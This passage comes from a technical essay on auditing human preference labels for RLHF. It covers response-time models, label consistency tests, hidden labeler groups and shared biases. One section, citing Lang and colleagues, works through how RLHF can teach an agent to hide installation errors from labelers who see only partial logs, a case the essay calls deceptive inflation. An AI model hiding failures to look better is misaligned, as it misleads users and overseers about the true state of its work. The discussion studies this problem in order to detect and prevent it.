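Careful people disagree about close pairs, so guessing is easier to detect on questions they would all answer the same way. In one of the paper's models, a labeler tries on a fraction θ of questions and guesses on the rest. If every careful person would give the same answer, a labeler with θ = 0.5 is right 75% of the time and has a 4% chance of getting 11 questions in a row right. If careful people split 60–40, the same labeler gives the majority answer 55% of the time instead of 60%. Distinguishing those two rates with a 5% chance of error either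 way would take about 1,050 questions.

Known-answer questions should look ordinary because labelers who recognize a test may try harder only on it. In an experiment on the online research platform Prolific, questions chosen by these criteria revealed people's behavior better than standard attention checks, which tell people to give a particular response. But the method uses a reward model to help choose the questions, so any bias the model shares with labelers could affect which answers look certain.

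Passing these questions shows that a labeler is paying attention, but not that their other choices are unbiased. A careful labeler might always reject the dangerous dose and still prefer the longer of two safe answers just because it is longer. To measure that bias, the auditor needs the earlier task in which both answers are correct and only their length differs.

### Finding hidden groups with rankings of three

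If repeated questions show stable disagreement, the developer may want to know which groups of people disagree and about what. Anonymous comparisons between two responses may not reveal this, even with unlimited data. Suppose half the labelers rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it also would in a population where all six possible rankings were equally common.

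Asking people to rank all three replies distinguishes these populations, because the first produces only two rankings and the second produces six. Asking only for the best of the three would also be enough, because nobody in the first population chooses B but a third of the second does. A developer who wants one reply that nobody strongly dislikes might choose B for the first population but would have no reason to favor it for the second.

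Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis studied this problem for DPO when the developer doesn't know which group a labeler belongs to. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they argue that labels from groups with different preferences can mix in ways that nobody can separate without further assumptions or richer feedback. Saravanan and colleagues report that responses involving three options, or other rankings, can make the groups identifiable in that setting. This fits the earlier result that choices among three options can reveal correlated tastes that choices between two can't.

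Linking each person's comparisons can also help. In the first population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C. In the second, only a third of the people who prefer A to B also prefer B to C. This example is easy because the labelers make no random errors and there are only three replies, so it doesn't show that linked comparisons are enough in general.

Some versions of DPO try to infer hidden groups of labelers and train a policy for each group. They may return groups even if the data don't determine them, so the auditor should first test the algorithm on simulated labelers whose groups are known. Rankings don't remove bias, because a group that likes long replies for a bad reason will also rank them highly.

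| Addition | What it separates | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | Stable disagreement from random choices | The second answer doesn't depend on the first, and preferences haven't changed | Extra labels on questions people have already answered |
| Abstention | A missing preference from a real one | People abstain only when they have no preference | Fewer comparisons, and a temptation to skip hard pairs |
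| Labeler identities | Consistent labelers from careless or contrary ones | People share one ranking, most follow it, and their questions overlap | Record-keeping, privacy protection and enough labels per person |
| Known-answer questions | Effort from guessing, without relying on the majority | The answers are right, and people treat the questions as ordinary ones | Time to write and check questions that reveal little about preferences |
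| Rankings of three | Groups whose differences cancel out in pairwise totals | People apply the same values when ranking as when comparing pairs | More reading and effort for each judgment |

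## Using response times to measure strength of preference

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times can help measure how strong a preference is. If one labeler chooses the first response in three seconds and another chooses it in thirty, an ordinary preference label is the same for both. Recording response times takes no extra work from labelers, unlike repeated questions, abstentions and rankings.

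### How evidence builds up to a choice

The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology and neuroscience, relates choices to response times. It describes a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. The total drifts toward the preferred response at an average rate v, which represents the strength of preference, while random noise moves it up and down. The labeler chooses the first response if the total reaches +b and the second if it reaches −b. A higher boundary b describes a more cautious labeler, who waits for more evidence.

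A strong preference drives the total to the boundary quickly, and nearly always to the same one, so choices are fast and consistent. With a weak preference, noise matters more, and choices are slower and less consistent. Without the times, this is the Bradley–Terry model again, with v as the score gap and 2b as the inverse temperature β:

P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

To recover v, score each choice of the first response as +1 and each choice of the second as −1. At the moment of choice the total equals b times this score, so on average it equals b × average choice. The average total also equals v × average time, because the noise averages out to zero. Therefore

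average choice / average time = v / b

With b = 1 and noise whose variance grows by 1 per unit of time, the model gives:

| Rate v | Chooses first response | Average choice | Average time | Choice divided by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2 |

The second preference is four times as strong, but the average choice only about doubles. The shorter time accounts for the rest.

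Response times help most when choices are nearly certain. Labelers with rates of 3 and 4 choose the first response 99.8% and 99.97% of the time. Telling them apart by their choices alone would take thousands of labels, but their average response times are 0.33 and 0.25. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove a general version of this for rewards that are a weighted sum of features. As the rewards get larger, the error of an estimate from choices alone grows exponentially, while the error of their estimate, which also uses response times, grows much more slowly.

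Response times can also help in the earlier example of Ana and Ben, whose choices (log-odds of 1 and 2, in opposite directions) couldn't show who cared more. If both have a boundary of 1, Ben's rate is 1, twice Ana's, and his average choice takes 0.76 units of time. If his boundary is 4 instead and hers is still 1, his rate is 0.25, half of Ana's, and his average choice takes about 12 units.

This comparison assumes that evidence is equally noisy for both people. Doubling someone's rate, boundary and noise together leaves all their choices and response times unchanged. Using response times therefore replaces an assumption about β with one about noise, which may be easier to defend.

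### Averaging people who disagree

Differences in strength matter when labelers disagree. Suppose three labelers, all with a boundary of 1, compare the same two responses:

| Labeler | Rate v | Average choice | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +4 | +1.00 | 0.25 |
| Second | −1 | −0.76 | 0.76 |
| Third | −1 | −0.76 | 0.76 |
| Average | +0.67 | −0.17 | 0.59 |

The average preference favors the first response, but labelers choose the second 59% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled choices would rank the second response higher, no matter how many labels it had. That is a mistake if the developer wants the response with the highest average value, but not if the developer wants to follow the majority.

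Dividing the pooled average choice by the pooled average time gives −0.30, which still has the wrong sign. The ratio works for one person at a time, so using it here would require knowing who gave each label and having many labels from each person.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found a way to estimate the average preference from anonymous labels, even if each person gives only one. They multiply each choice, +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on how long it took, and then average the results. With a boundary of 1, the weight is 3.0 for a choice that takes 0.25 units of time, 1.0 for 0.5 units, 0.16 for 1 unit and 0.004 for 2 units. They prove that, with the right boundary, a person's weighted choices average to exactly their rate v, whatever that rate is. The average over a mixed group is therefore the group's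 average preference.

The weights depend on the boundary, which the developer doesn't know. Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest choices, because the frequency of very fast choices depends much more on the height of the boundary than on the strength of preference. This requires all labelers to share one boundary. If they don't, the estimate approaches the lowest boundary in the group.

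Suppose the lowest boundary is 1, and a more cautious labeler with a boundary of 2 takes 2 units of time to choose. That choice should have a weight of 0.50 but gets 0.004, so cautious people's choices hardly count. No method can learn an arbitrary mix of boundaries and preferences from one label per person. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each known group, such as people who use the same labeling interface.

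When the shared boundary holds, the benefit of using response times can be large. A worst-case result cited in the paper implies that with choices alone and a β of 8, no method can guarantee more than about a quarter of the best possible average value, even with unlimited data. With response times, the paper's method approaches the best possible value as the data grow.

### What times reveal without a model of the noise

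The drift-diffusion model specifies exactly how response time depends on strength of preference. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) examines what economists can learn from a weaker assumption, that a person chooses faster when they feel a larger difference in value between two options, whichever they favor. The paper assumes that this difference varies from one occasion to the next and defines the person's preference as its average.

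Without response times, we can't infer anything about this average from choices unless we assume something about the noise. Suppose a labeler feels a difference of +1 in favor of response A 70% of the time and a difference of −3, in favor of B, the other 30%. The labeler usually chooses A, but the average is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, which favors B. We could suspect this from the response times, because the labeler would choose B faster than A.

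Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that a person who chooses A with probability p cannot prefer B on average if, for every time t,

share of B choices made by time t ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × share of A choices made by time t

The condition is that, for every response-time cutoff, the person chose A at least as often as B among choices made within that time. These are the choices where the felt difference exceeded a certain size. So if the condition holds at every cutoff, differences above any given size favor A at least as often as B, and the average difference can't favor B.

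Suppose a labeler judges the same pair 100 times and chooses A 70 times. If 10 of the A choices and 20 of the B choices take less than five seconds, the condition fails, and the preference remains uncertain. The failure would also be evidence against the drift-diffusion model, because Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that standard versions of the model always satisfy the condition, apart from chance variation in a small sample.

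The result can't determine which response the three labelers in the example prefer on average. The fastest choices favor the first response, but all the choices together favor the second, so the condition holds for neither. Under the weaker assumption, response times show that the first labeler's preference is stronger than the others', but not how much stronger. If it were +1.5 instead of +4, the average would favor the second response. The drift-diffusion model gives an answer only because it assumes an exact relationship between time and strength.

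If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank two responses that nobody has compared directly. When people usually choose C over both A and B but take longer to choose it over A, A is probably closer to C in value and therefore better than B. The comparison should use a percentile of the response times that depends on the choice rate, not the average. For example, if people choose C over A 80% of the time, the comparison should use the 25th percentile of the response times for those choices of C.

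### Results with simulated and human times

Much of the evidence that response times improve reward models comes from simulated times. Sawarni and colleagues designed a training method in which small errors in the estimated average response times barely affect the learned rewards. They tested it on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images, and treated an existing reward model's scores as the true preferences. They then simulated both the choices and the response times with the drift-diffusion model. Their method recovered the scores more accurately than training on choices alone, which shows that it works if people behave as the drift-diffusion model assumes.

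*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of response times. It ranks comparisons from fastest to slowest within a group, such as those made by one labeler, and trains the reward model to give faster comparisons larger score gaps. In simulations where labelers worked at different speeds, it matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using 61% to 83% as much data.

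Kaufmann and colleagues then tried real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared AI responses. Grouping the comparisons by labeler and text length should have removed some irrelevant differences in timing, but the times still didn't help. The method can benefit from a good measure of strength, because accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by 3.0 percentage points when it used agreement among four labelers instead of time. They suggest that the recorded times were misleading because they included time spent answering further questions and writing justifications.

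Human response times have been more useful in simpler decisions. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025), participants chose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. A model fitted to 100 of each person's choices and their response times predicted another 40 choices with an average error rate of 6%, better than a model trained on choices alone. Including response times also made people appear more patient.

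The 2026 study of mixed groups used data from 98 people in the same experiment. It compared an estimate from 5,000 anonymous choices and their response times with the average of preferences fitted to each person separately. The estimate's direction, which represents how people trade money against delay, differed from that average by about 4 degrees, compared with 6 or 7 degrees when using choices alone. This gain is modest, and the average itself came from choices, so it wasn't an independent measure of what people valued.

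*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to predict a new person's choices from a few examples. Adding response times raised accuracy from 69% to 88% for simulated people unlike those in training, but lowered it slightly, from 93% to 91%, for simulated people like those in training. In an experiment where 42 people chose between gambles on snacks and other foods, response times raised accuracy for unfamiliar participants from 63% to 71%, given 16 examples.

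The gains in human data therefore come from choices about money and food, where people can take in both options quickly. The one test on AI responses found no benefit. That result may not apply to a cleaner method of recording response times, but the simulated gains still may not carry over to RLHF.

### What else changes response times

The most obvious problem is that response times include reading time. Suppose reading adds 3 units of time to every choice in the first table. Dividing average choice by average time now gives 0.12 and 0.28, so a preference that is four times as strong looks only 2.4 times as strong. The larger the share of time spent reading, the less information response times add to the choices. Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate a fixed reading time together with the boundary, but leave varying reading times to future work. Reading time will vary in RLHF because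 replies differ in length, so preferences between long replies will tend to look weaker than they are. People may also decide while reading, in which case subtracting the reading time removes part of the decision time.

A few distractions can have a large effect. If one choice in 50 includes a pause of 24 time units, the average time for a labeler with a rate of 2 doubles from 0.48 to 0.96, and the apparent strength of preference halves.

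Paying people to work fast can have the opposite effect by lowering their boundary. Suppose a labeler has a rate of 1 and the boundary falls from 1 to 0.5. The average time falls from 0.76 to 0.23 and the ratio doubles, so the labeler's preference seems twice as strong. A stronger preference would have made the choices more consistent as well as faster, but the labeler now picks the preferred response 73% of the time, down from 88%. The choices can therefore be used to tell the two explanations apart. Natural differences in caution between labelers cause the same confusion.

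An auditor could check for each of these influences:

| Influence | Check |
|---|---|
| Reading time | Ask some labelers to read the pairs without judging them, and compare their times with those of labelers who choose |
| Reply length | Put the same obvious mistake in short and long replies, and see whether times rise while choices stay equally consistent |
| Distraction | Log when the labeler leaves the window or stops scrolling, set a cutoff for pauses in advance, and repeat the analysis with another cutoff |
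| Speed incentives | Assign pay schemes at random, and see whether the estimated preferences differ between them |
| Differing caution | Use repeated questions to estimate each labeler's boundary, and see whether separate boundaries change the ranking |

Repeated questions also let the auditor test the drift-diffusion model directly. In the basic model, the time a person takes on a given pair doesn't depend on which response they choose, so their occasional choices of the less preferred response should take as long as their other choices. Psychologists find that errors are faster than correct answers in some difficult tasks, which the basic model can't explain. The auditor has to run this test within each person, because pooling people with strong and weak preferences can create a difference in response times even if everyone follows the model.

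Finally, the auditor can shuffle the times among comparisons and train the reward model again. If the model does just as well, the real times added nothing. Kaufmann and colleagues used this control in their simulations. It is needed because a gain in accuracy on held-out labels may come from the training method and not from the times. In a similar control on MultiPref, even random rankings of strength improved that accuracy over ordinary training.

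### Noise, values and bias

If these checks succeed, response times can help separate noise from strength of preference, but they generally don't separate bias from values. In the earlier length example, two labelers made identical choices although only one had a length bias. If both the length weight and the bias affect the rate at which evidence accumulates, the two labelers have the same rate on every pair. On average, they make the same choices in the same time, so no amount of response-time data can distinguish them.

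Some biases produce a distinctive pattern in response times. A labeler who leans toward the left response before reading anything starts closer to the decision boundary for that response, so their fastest choices favor the left more than their slowest ones do. This pattern could help an auditor detect position bias, though swapping the responses is simpler.

Using response times can even make a bias worse. A labeler who glances at two replies and picks the longer one will be very fast. With a boundary of 1, a choice made in 0.05 units of time has a weight of 19, compared with 1 for a choice made in 0.5 units. A few such labelers could therefore make length look extremely valuable.

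Some economists interpret fast choices as instinctive and slow ones as the result of deliberation. On that view, a quick choice of the longer reply should count for less, whereas under the drift-diffusion model it counts for more. Choosing between these interpretations requires a normative assumption.

Separating the length bias from the length weight still requires the earlier task with two correct replies, though response times might reduce the number of labels that task needs.

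## Checking real labels for stability and for shared errors

An auditor can compare estimates with the true values of simulated labelers, but real labelers' values are unknown, so the auditor has to look for indirect signs that the estimates are wrong. The easiest sign to find is instability. Someone who gives very different answers to the same question probably has no settled preference about it. A shared error, which all or nearly all labelers make in the same direction, is harder to find because the labels can still be stable.

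### Four kinds of response and four tests

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether labels record preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference and answers only because the task requires it. A person forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the context. A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task or with how the person did it, such as confusion about the scale. A genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes, although it may still be weakly formed.

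Their four tests all ask for the same judgment under different conditions:

| Test | What the auditor does | What inconsistent answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Repeats the question later | A non-attitude |
| Wording | Asks the same thing in different words | A constructed preference |
| Order | Swaps the two responses | Hasty or careless answers |
| Related items | Asks several questions about the same value | No coherent position, or a real but unsettled one |

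These interpretations are only rough guides, because people with no preference may also react to wording, and people with a real preference may change their minds.

### How much ratings changed in two datasets

PRISM contains some accidental repeats, in which the same person rated the same model's identical reply to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, with an average difference of 35 points. They judged 25 of these cases to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, 4 to be measurement artifacts and 1 to be a genuine but unsettled preference.

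One person rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain it. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference, since the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. In a third case, the model had just repeated the prompt, and the labeler rated this at 47 one time and 1 the other.

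The scores alone don't determine these categories. The researchers relied heavily on the content, so it is not surprising that they classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. An inattentive labeler could have produced the same scores. PRISM labelers also rated two or more replies at a time, so a greeting's score might have depended on the replies shown beside it. The researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the cases don't show how often people contradict themselves.

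The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), has 100 people's ratings of the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, from 0 to 100. To test whether wording affects ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in it and judged three to be equivalent. On those three, a person's two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases, but by more than 30 in 17%. In each of the other four pairs, one prompt seemed clearly more harmful, but in 8% of cases a person rated it more than 15 points lower than the other prompt.

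The three equivalent pairs show why the auditor should look at averages as well as individual changes:

| Topic of the equivalent prompts | Average for one wording | Average for the other | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts about bank executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

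For the app prompts, many people changed their ratings a lot, but the changes nearly canceled out. For the reactor prompts, ratings averaged 15 points lower under one wording. Random changes would largely cancel out across the 91 people who rated both, so the wording seems to have pushed many of them in the same direction. However, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and someone could reasonably see a difference between ignoring a reactor's alarms and suppressing its automatic shutdown.

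PluriHarms also has no exact repeats, so the 17% includes ordinary noise as well as any effect of wording. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains the 17%, because people who failed attention checks were excluded and the rest gave sensible ratings to clear cases. This makes constant inattention unlikely, but people may still have had occasional lapses.

Asking people to confirm an earlier choice is a weaker test than asking the question again. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a study in which the experimenter secretly swapped people's stated preferences, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that a labeler's agreement with a recorded choice isn't strong evidence that the record is right, though it doesn't mean that the people in the study would have chosen differently if asked again.

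### What the filtering result measured

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent labelers reverses the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. For this filter, they measured inconsistency by how much each person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy or child harm, rather than by repeated questions or the reworded pairs.

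Three language models assigned the prompts to themes, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each person and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak or missing preferences.

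Careful labelers can look inconsistent on this measure, though. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts at 11 levels of harm, from completely benign to clearly harmful. Suppose someone rates five privacy prompts at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because the prompts differ that much. The variance is 800. If random sets of this person's ratings also have a variance of 800, the ratio is 1, even if the person would repeat every rating exactly. Someone with the same variance across random sets who rates the five prompts at 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100 has a ratio of 0.06 and looks far more consistent.

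The researchers split the labelers at the median ratio, so the "high-inconsistency" group was half of the roughly 100 people. The half with lower ratios gave ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average than the other half's. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the high-ratio half raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

To measure the effect on classifications, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five labelers and classified a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels from the low-ratio half classified 17 prompts differently from panels drawn from everyone, and panels from the high-ratio half classified 11 differently. The total is 28 of the 150 prompts, or 18.7%, which is probably the source of the reported 18.6%. If so, filtering out the high-ratio half changes the classification of only 17 prompts, or 11.3%.

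Even that figure is probably high for an ordinary dataset, because Li and colleagues chose 64% of their prompts from the middle three levels of harm, where a small change in the panel can easily reverse a majority. Comparing the result with panels from randomly chosen halves would show how many reversals come from the ratio and how many from using fewer people.

### Noise or unusual views

It is unclear whether the filter removes noise or people with unusual but real views. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that more inconsistent people, who had higher ratios, gave lower harm ratings overall (a correlation of −0.65), so treating everyone equally gives more weight to lenient judgments than a filtered average would. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. The researchers conclude that the inconsistency doesn't come from particular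 groups or from a few bad labelers.

The people removed may still have had real views, and some may have had stable reasons for being lenient. Strictness alone could also lower the ratio, because someone who rates every prompt in a serious theme near 100 shows little variation within that theme. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that strict cutoffs can discard valid labels and leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward model.

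Li and colleagues present evidence that much of the disagreement in the same dataset is real. They gave the language model GPT-4.1 examples of ratings for 100 prompts and had it predict individual people's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points when the examples were the person's own ratings, and about 25 points when they were the group's averages. If people differed from the average only because of random noise, their own ratings would not have improved the predictions. Some of the improvement may come from how people use the scale, since a person who rates everything high is predictable without having unusual values. Traits such as education and experience with toxic content online also predicted ratings, but together they explained only 7% of the variation.

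Exact repeats would give a fairer basis for filtering than the inconsistency ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. If a labeler's true rate of agreeing with their own earlier answer on two-way choices is 80%, 20 repeats give a 95% interval of about 62% to 98%. That is enough for a rough check that identifies many people who answer at random, who would agree with themselves half the time, but not enough to rank the others reliably. The auditor should also compare the results with and without the flagged people, to see whether removing them also removes a particular opinion.

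### Stable labels that are wrong in the same direction

Biased labelers can pass all these tests. Someone who picks the longer of two equally good replies 98% of the time will give the same answer twice 96% of the time, and swapping the order of the replies won't reveal the bias. If all the labelers share a bias, such as a preference for longer replies or a confident tone, agreement among them will be high too.

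Labelers can also be consistent because they are all answering a question other than the one intended. If the instructions define "helpful" as solving the user's problem, but labelers take it to mean friendly or informative, their answers may be stable and sincere. Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency tests can't detect this. They recommend interviewing labelers about how they understand the criteria, and checking whether particular questions work differently for different groups. An auditor could also give a random half of the labelers a more detailed definition. If it changes their choices, the original wording was unclear to at least some of them.

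Labelers' beliefs about the AI system also affect their labels. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* reports a human study in which beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed people's preferences, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. A labeler who thinks a robot can recover from a risky move may approve of the move, while another with the same values who thinks it can't recover may reject it. If all the labelers receive the same misleading description of the robot, they may all make the same mistake.

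Reward models can show similar patterns, though it is harder to tell where the patterns come from. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly 19 features of a text affected a reward model's scores, which ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. With the other features held constant, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text, and eloquent text scored 0.81 points higher than text that wasn't eloquent. Rewriting responses in a more positive tone made the model more likely to disagree with the human labels.

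Some of the model's bias toward eloquent text came from outside this dataset. Before training on the dataset's 160,800 comparisons, the model gave eloquent text an even larger bonus of 1.40 points. The study therefore shows that a reward model can favor an unintended quality, but it does not show that these labelers favored eloquence.

### When labelers see only part of what happened

Labelers who see the same incomplete evidence can make the same mistake. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but seemed to be holding the ball, so people rewarded the wrong behavior. Asking the same people to watch the video again wouldn't have helped.

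Lang and colleagues explain how training can turn this kind of mistake into deception. A standard reward model doesn't account for what labelers believe about things they can't see, so it learns how good the behavior looks to them.

The earlier example of an agent that installs software and can hide error messages shows how this happens, here with illustrative numbers. A successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −8 because the user doesn't know about it. Skipping the installation is worth 0. The installation succeeds half the time.

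An empty log could mean that the agent hid an error or skipped the installation. If labelers think there is a 25% chance that it hid an error, they would value the log at 0.25 × (−8) + 0.75 × 0 = −2, which is better than a visible error.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as labelers see it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1.0 | 4.0 |
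| Skips the installation | 0.0 | −2.0 |

The agent should show errors, but RLHF trains it to hide them. If labelers were more suspicious and thought there was a 75% chance that an empty log meant a hidden error, they would value the log at −6, and hiding errors would look worse to them than showing them.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Compared with the best policy, the trained policy looks better to labelers and makes them overestimate its behavior more. Too much suspicion can cause a different problem, which they call overjustification, where the agent makes labelers underestimate its work less but serves the user worse. For example, if labelers assume that a quiet log means the agent did nothing, the agent may learn to produce long logs that prove it did the work, even though users would prefer not to read them.

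They prove that if a given sequence of events always produces the same observation, at least one of these problems must occur whenever RLHF prefers another policy to the one that is truly best. The same reasoning applies to DPO.

### When modeling beliefs helps

If the developer knows what labelers believe, it can fit a reward model that accounts for those beliefs, but the labels may still leave some values undetermined. In the example, the developer can learn from an empty log only that 0.25 times the value of a hidden failure plus 0.75 times the value of skipping is −2. A hidden failure could be worth −8 and skipping 0, or both could be worth −2.

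In principle, labelers with the same values but different beliefs could separate the two. Suppose the developer shows some labelers accurate records of a version of the agent that often hides errors, and they now think there is a 75% chance that an empty log from it means a hidden error. For them, the log has an apparent value of −6. The developer then has two equations:

0.25 × hidden failure + 0.75 × skipping = −2

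0.75 × hidden failure + 0.25 × skipping = −6

The only solution is −8 for a hidden failure and 0 for skipping. To find it, the developer needs to know both groups' beliefs, as well as β to convert choices into values.

Lang and colleagues tested belief modeling in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy. Belief modeling led to the best policy in three of them. In one of those three, the feedback left some values undetermined, and they attribute the success to luck. They also prove that when the feedback determines the values, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

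*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that people think about features of a long log, such as whether the robot grasped the ball and how fast it moved, since they probably don't form beliefs about every event. A labeler's judgment depends on how strongly they believe each feature is present and how much they value it.

If the labeler's beliefs about the videos vary enough, the feedback determines the labeler's view of all possible behavior. If the labeler believes that every video contains twice as much speed as grasping, the judgments reveal only the value of grasping plus twice the value of speed. Adding a video in which the labeler sees grasping but no speed separates the two values. Lang and Forré also show that an inexact belief model can work if it is flexible enough to represent whatever the true one can, and they suggest using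 large AI models to build one. They have not tested this proposal.

A length bias may also come from a false belief. In the earlier example, labelers had an accuracy weight of 1, a length weight of 0.1 and a length bias of 0.4. They would make the same choices if, instead of that bias, they falsely believed that each extra unit of length added 0.4 units of accuracy. An auditor could test this by asking labelers to estimate the accuracy of replies that experts have checked. If the labelers overestimate accuracy by 0.4 units for each extra unit of length, the false belief would explain the bias.

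### What a debiasing guarantee requires

Another approach is to find the features that matter and train the reward model only on those. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can work even if nobody knows in advance which features are irrelevant. The method compares labelers and keeps only the features that influence all of them.

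Suppose Ana's choices depend on accuracy, clarity and length, while Ben's depend on accuracy, clarity and flattery. The method keeps accuracy and clarity and discards length and flattery. The proof assumes unlimited data, enough variation among both texts and labelers, and scores that are weighted sums of the underlying features. It also has two requirements about people:

- Every labeler's judgment depends on every feature that should count.
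- No irrelevant feature influences every labeler.

If length also influences Ben, the method keeps length along with accuracy and clarity. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the labels would not distinguish length from a feature that should count. The guarantee therefore covers biases that only some labelers have, and it assumes there are no shared errors.

In theory, one labeler unaffected by length would be enough for the method to discard length. If 95% of people have a length bias, there is a 36% chance that everyone in a random group of 20 has it, but only a 0.6% chance in a group of 100. However, a larger group is more likely to include someone who ignores a quality that should count. If one labeler doesn't care about privacy, the method may discard privacy because it no longer influences everyone. With limited real data, it might also be impossible to recognize one unbiased person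 among 100.

The experiments tested an easier case, in which the developer already knows which feature is irrelevant. In one, Ng and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to some responses so that it usually accompanied the correct answer in training, then changed how often it did so in the test data. In the worst case, their reward model chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary one. This is an improvement, but 63% is still low when guessing gives about 50%.

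Even when the irrelevant feature is known, removing it can also remove a valuable one. This version of the method keeps only features that are statistically independent of the irrelevant feature. For example, if length is irrelevant but longer replies tend to be more accurate, the method could discard accuracy along with length.

### Evidence from outside the labels

To find a shared error, the auditor needs information that doesn't depend on the same people making the same judgment under the same conditions. Facts are the best source when available. The auditor can check a medical reply against current guidance, or inspect the computer to see whether the software works. If labelers prefer replies with factual mistakes whenever those replies are longer, the auditor has direct evidence of a shared error.

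Checking every label would be expensive, but the auditor can check a random sample. Suppose labelers who see only the usual logs choose an agent's run over an alternative 80% of the time. The auditor shows other labelers the complete record for 100 randomly selected pairs, and they choose that agent's run only 30% of the time. The 50-point difference is far too large to come from sampling error. It suggests that the missing information strongly affects the labels, and it provides an estimate of that effect for the whole dataset.

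Experts can help where there is no simple fact to check. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest comparing ordinary labelers' judgments with expert reviews for technical subjects such as reactor safety. But experts differ from other labelers in more than knowledge. They may share habits such as a liking for technical language. It is therefore useful to give some randomly chosen ordinary labelers more time or more information and see how their judgments change. Even then, treating the more informed judgment as better is a normative assumption, though often an easy one to defend.

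A second AI system may not provide an independent check. Revel and colleagues compared a reward model with GPT-4 Turbo, which judged the same responses. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human labels on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of those it ranked incorrectly both times. The agreement between the two systems doesn't show whether they found mistakes in the human labels or share a bias.

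### Changing length at random

When people agree in advance that a feature shouldn't matter, the auditor can change that feature at random and measure the effect. To test length, an editor writes a version of each reply that is one unit longer but contains the same information. Software then randomly selects which reply in each pair to show in its longer version. Labelers do their usual task without knowing what the test is about.

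Suppose reply A is better than reply B by 0.5 units of accuracy, and the two are otherwise equally long. With the values from the earlier example, β is 2, and the length weight and bias add up to 0.5. Labelers would choose as follows:

| Longer version | Log-odds of choosing A | Labelers who choose A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 2 | 88% |
| B | 2 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 | 50% |

The accuracy of the replies is the same in both rows, so the difference comes from length. Moving the extra unit from B to A changes the difference in length by two units and the log-odds by 2, so each unit adds 1 to the log-odds. With 100 labels in each row, the 95% interval for this effect runs from about 0.64 to 1.36. Dividing the effect by β gives 0.5.

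Longer replies may naturally contain more information or come from better models. Random assignment keeps these differences, and the hidden factors that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn about, from being mistaken for an effect of length.

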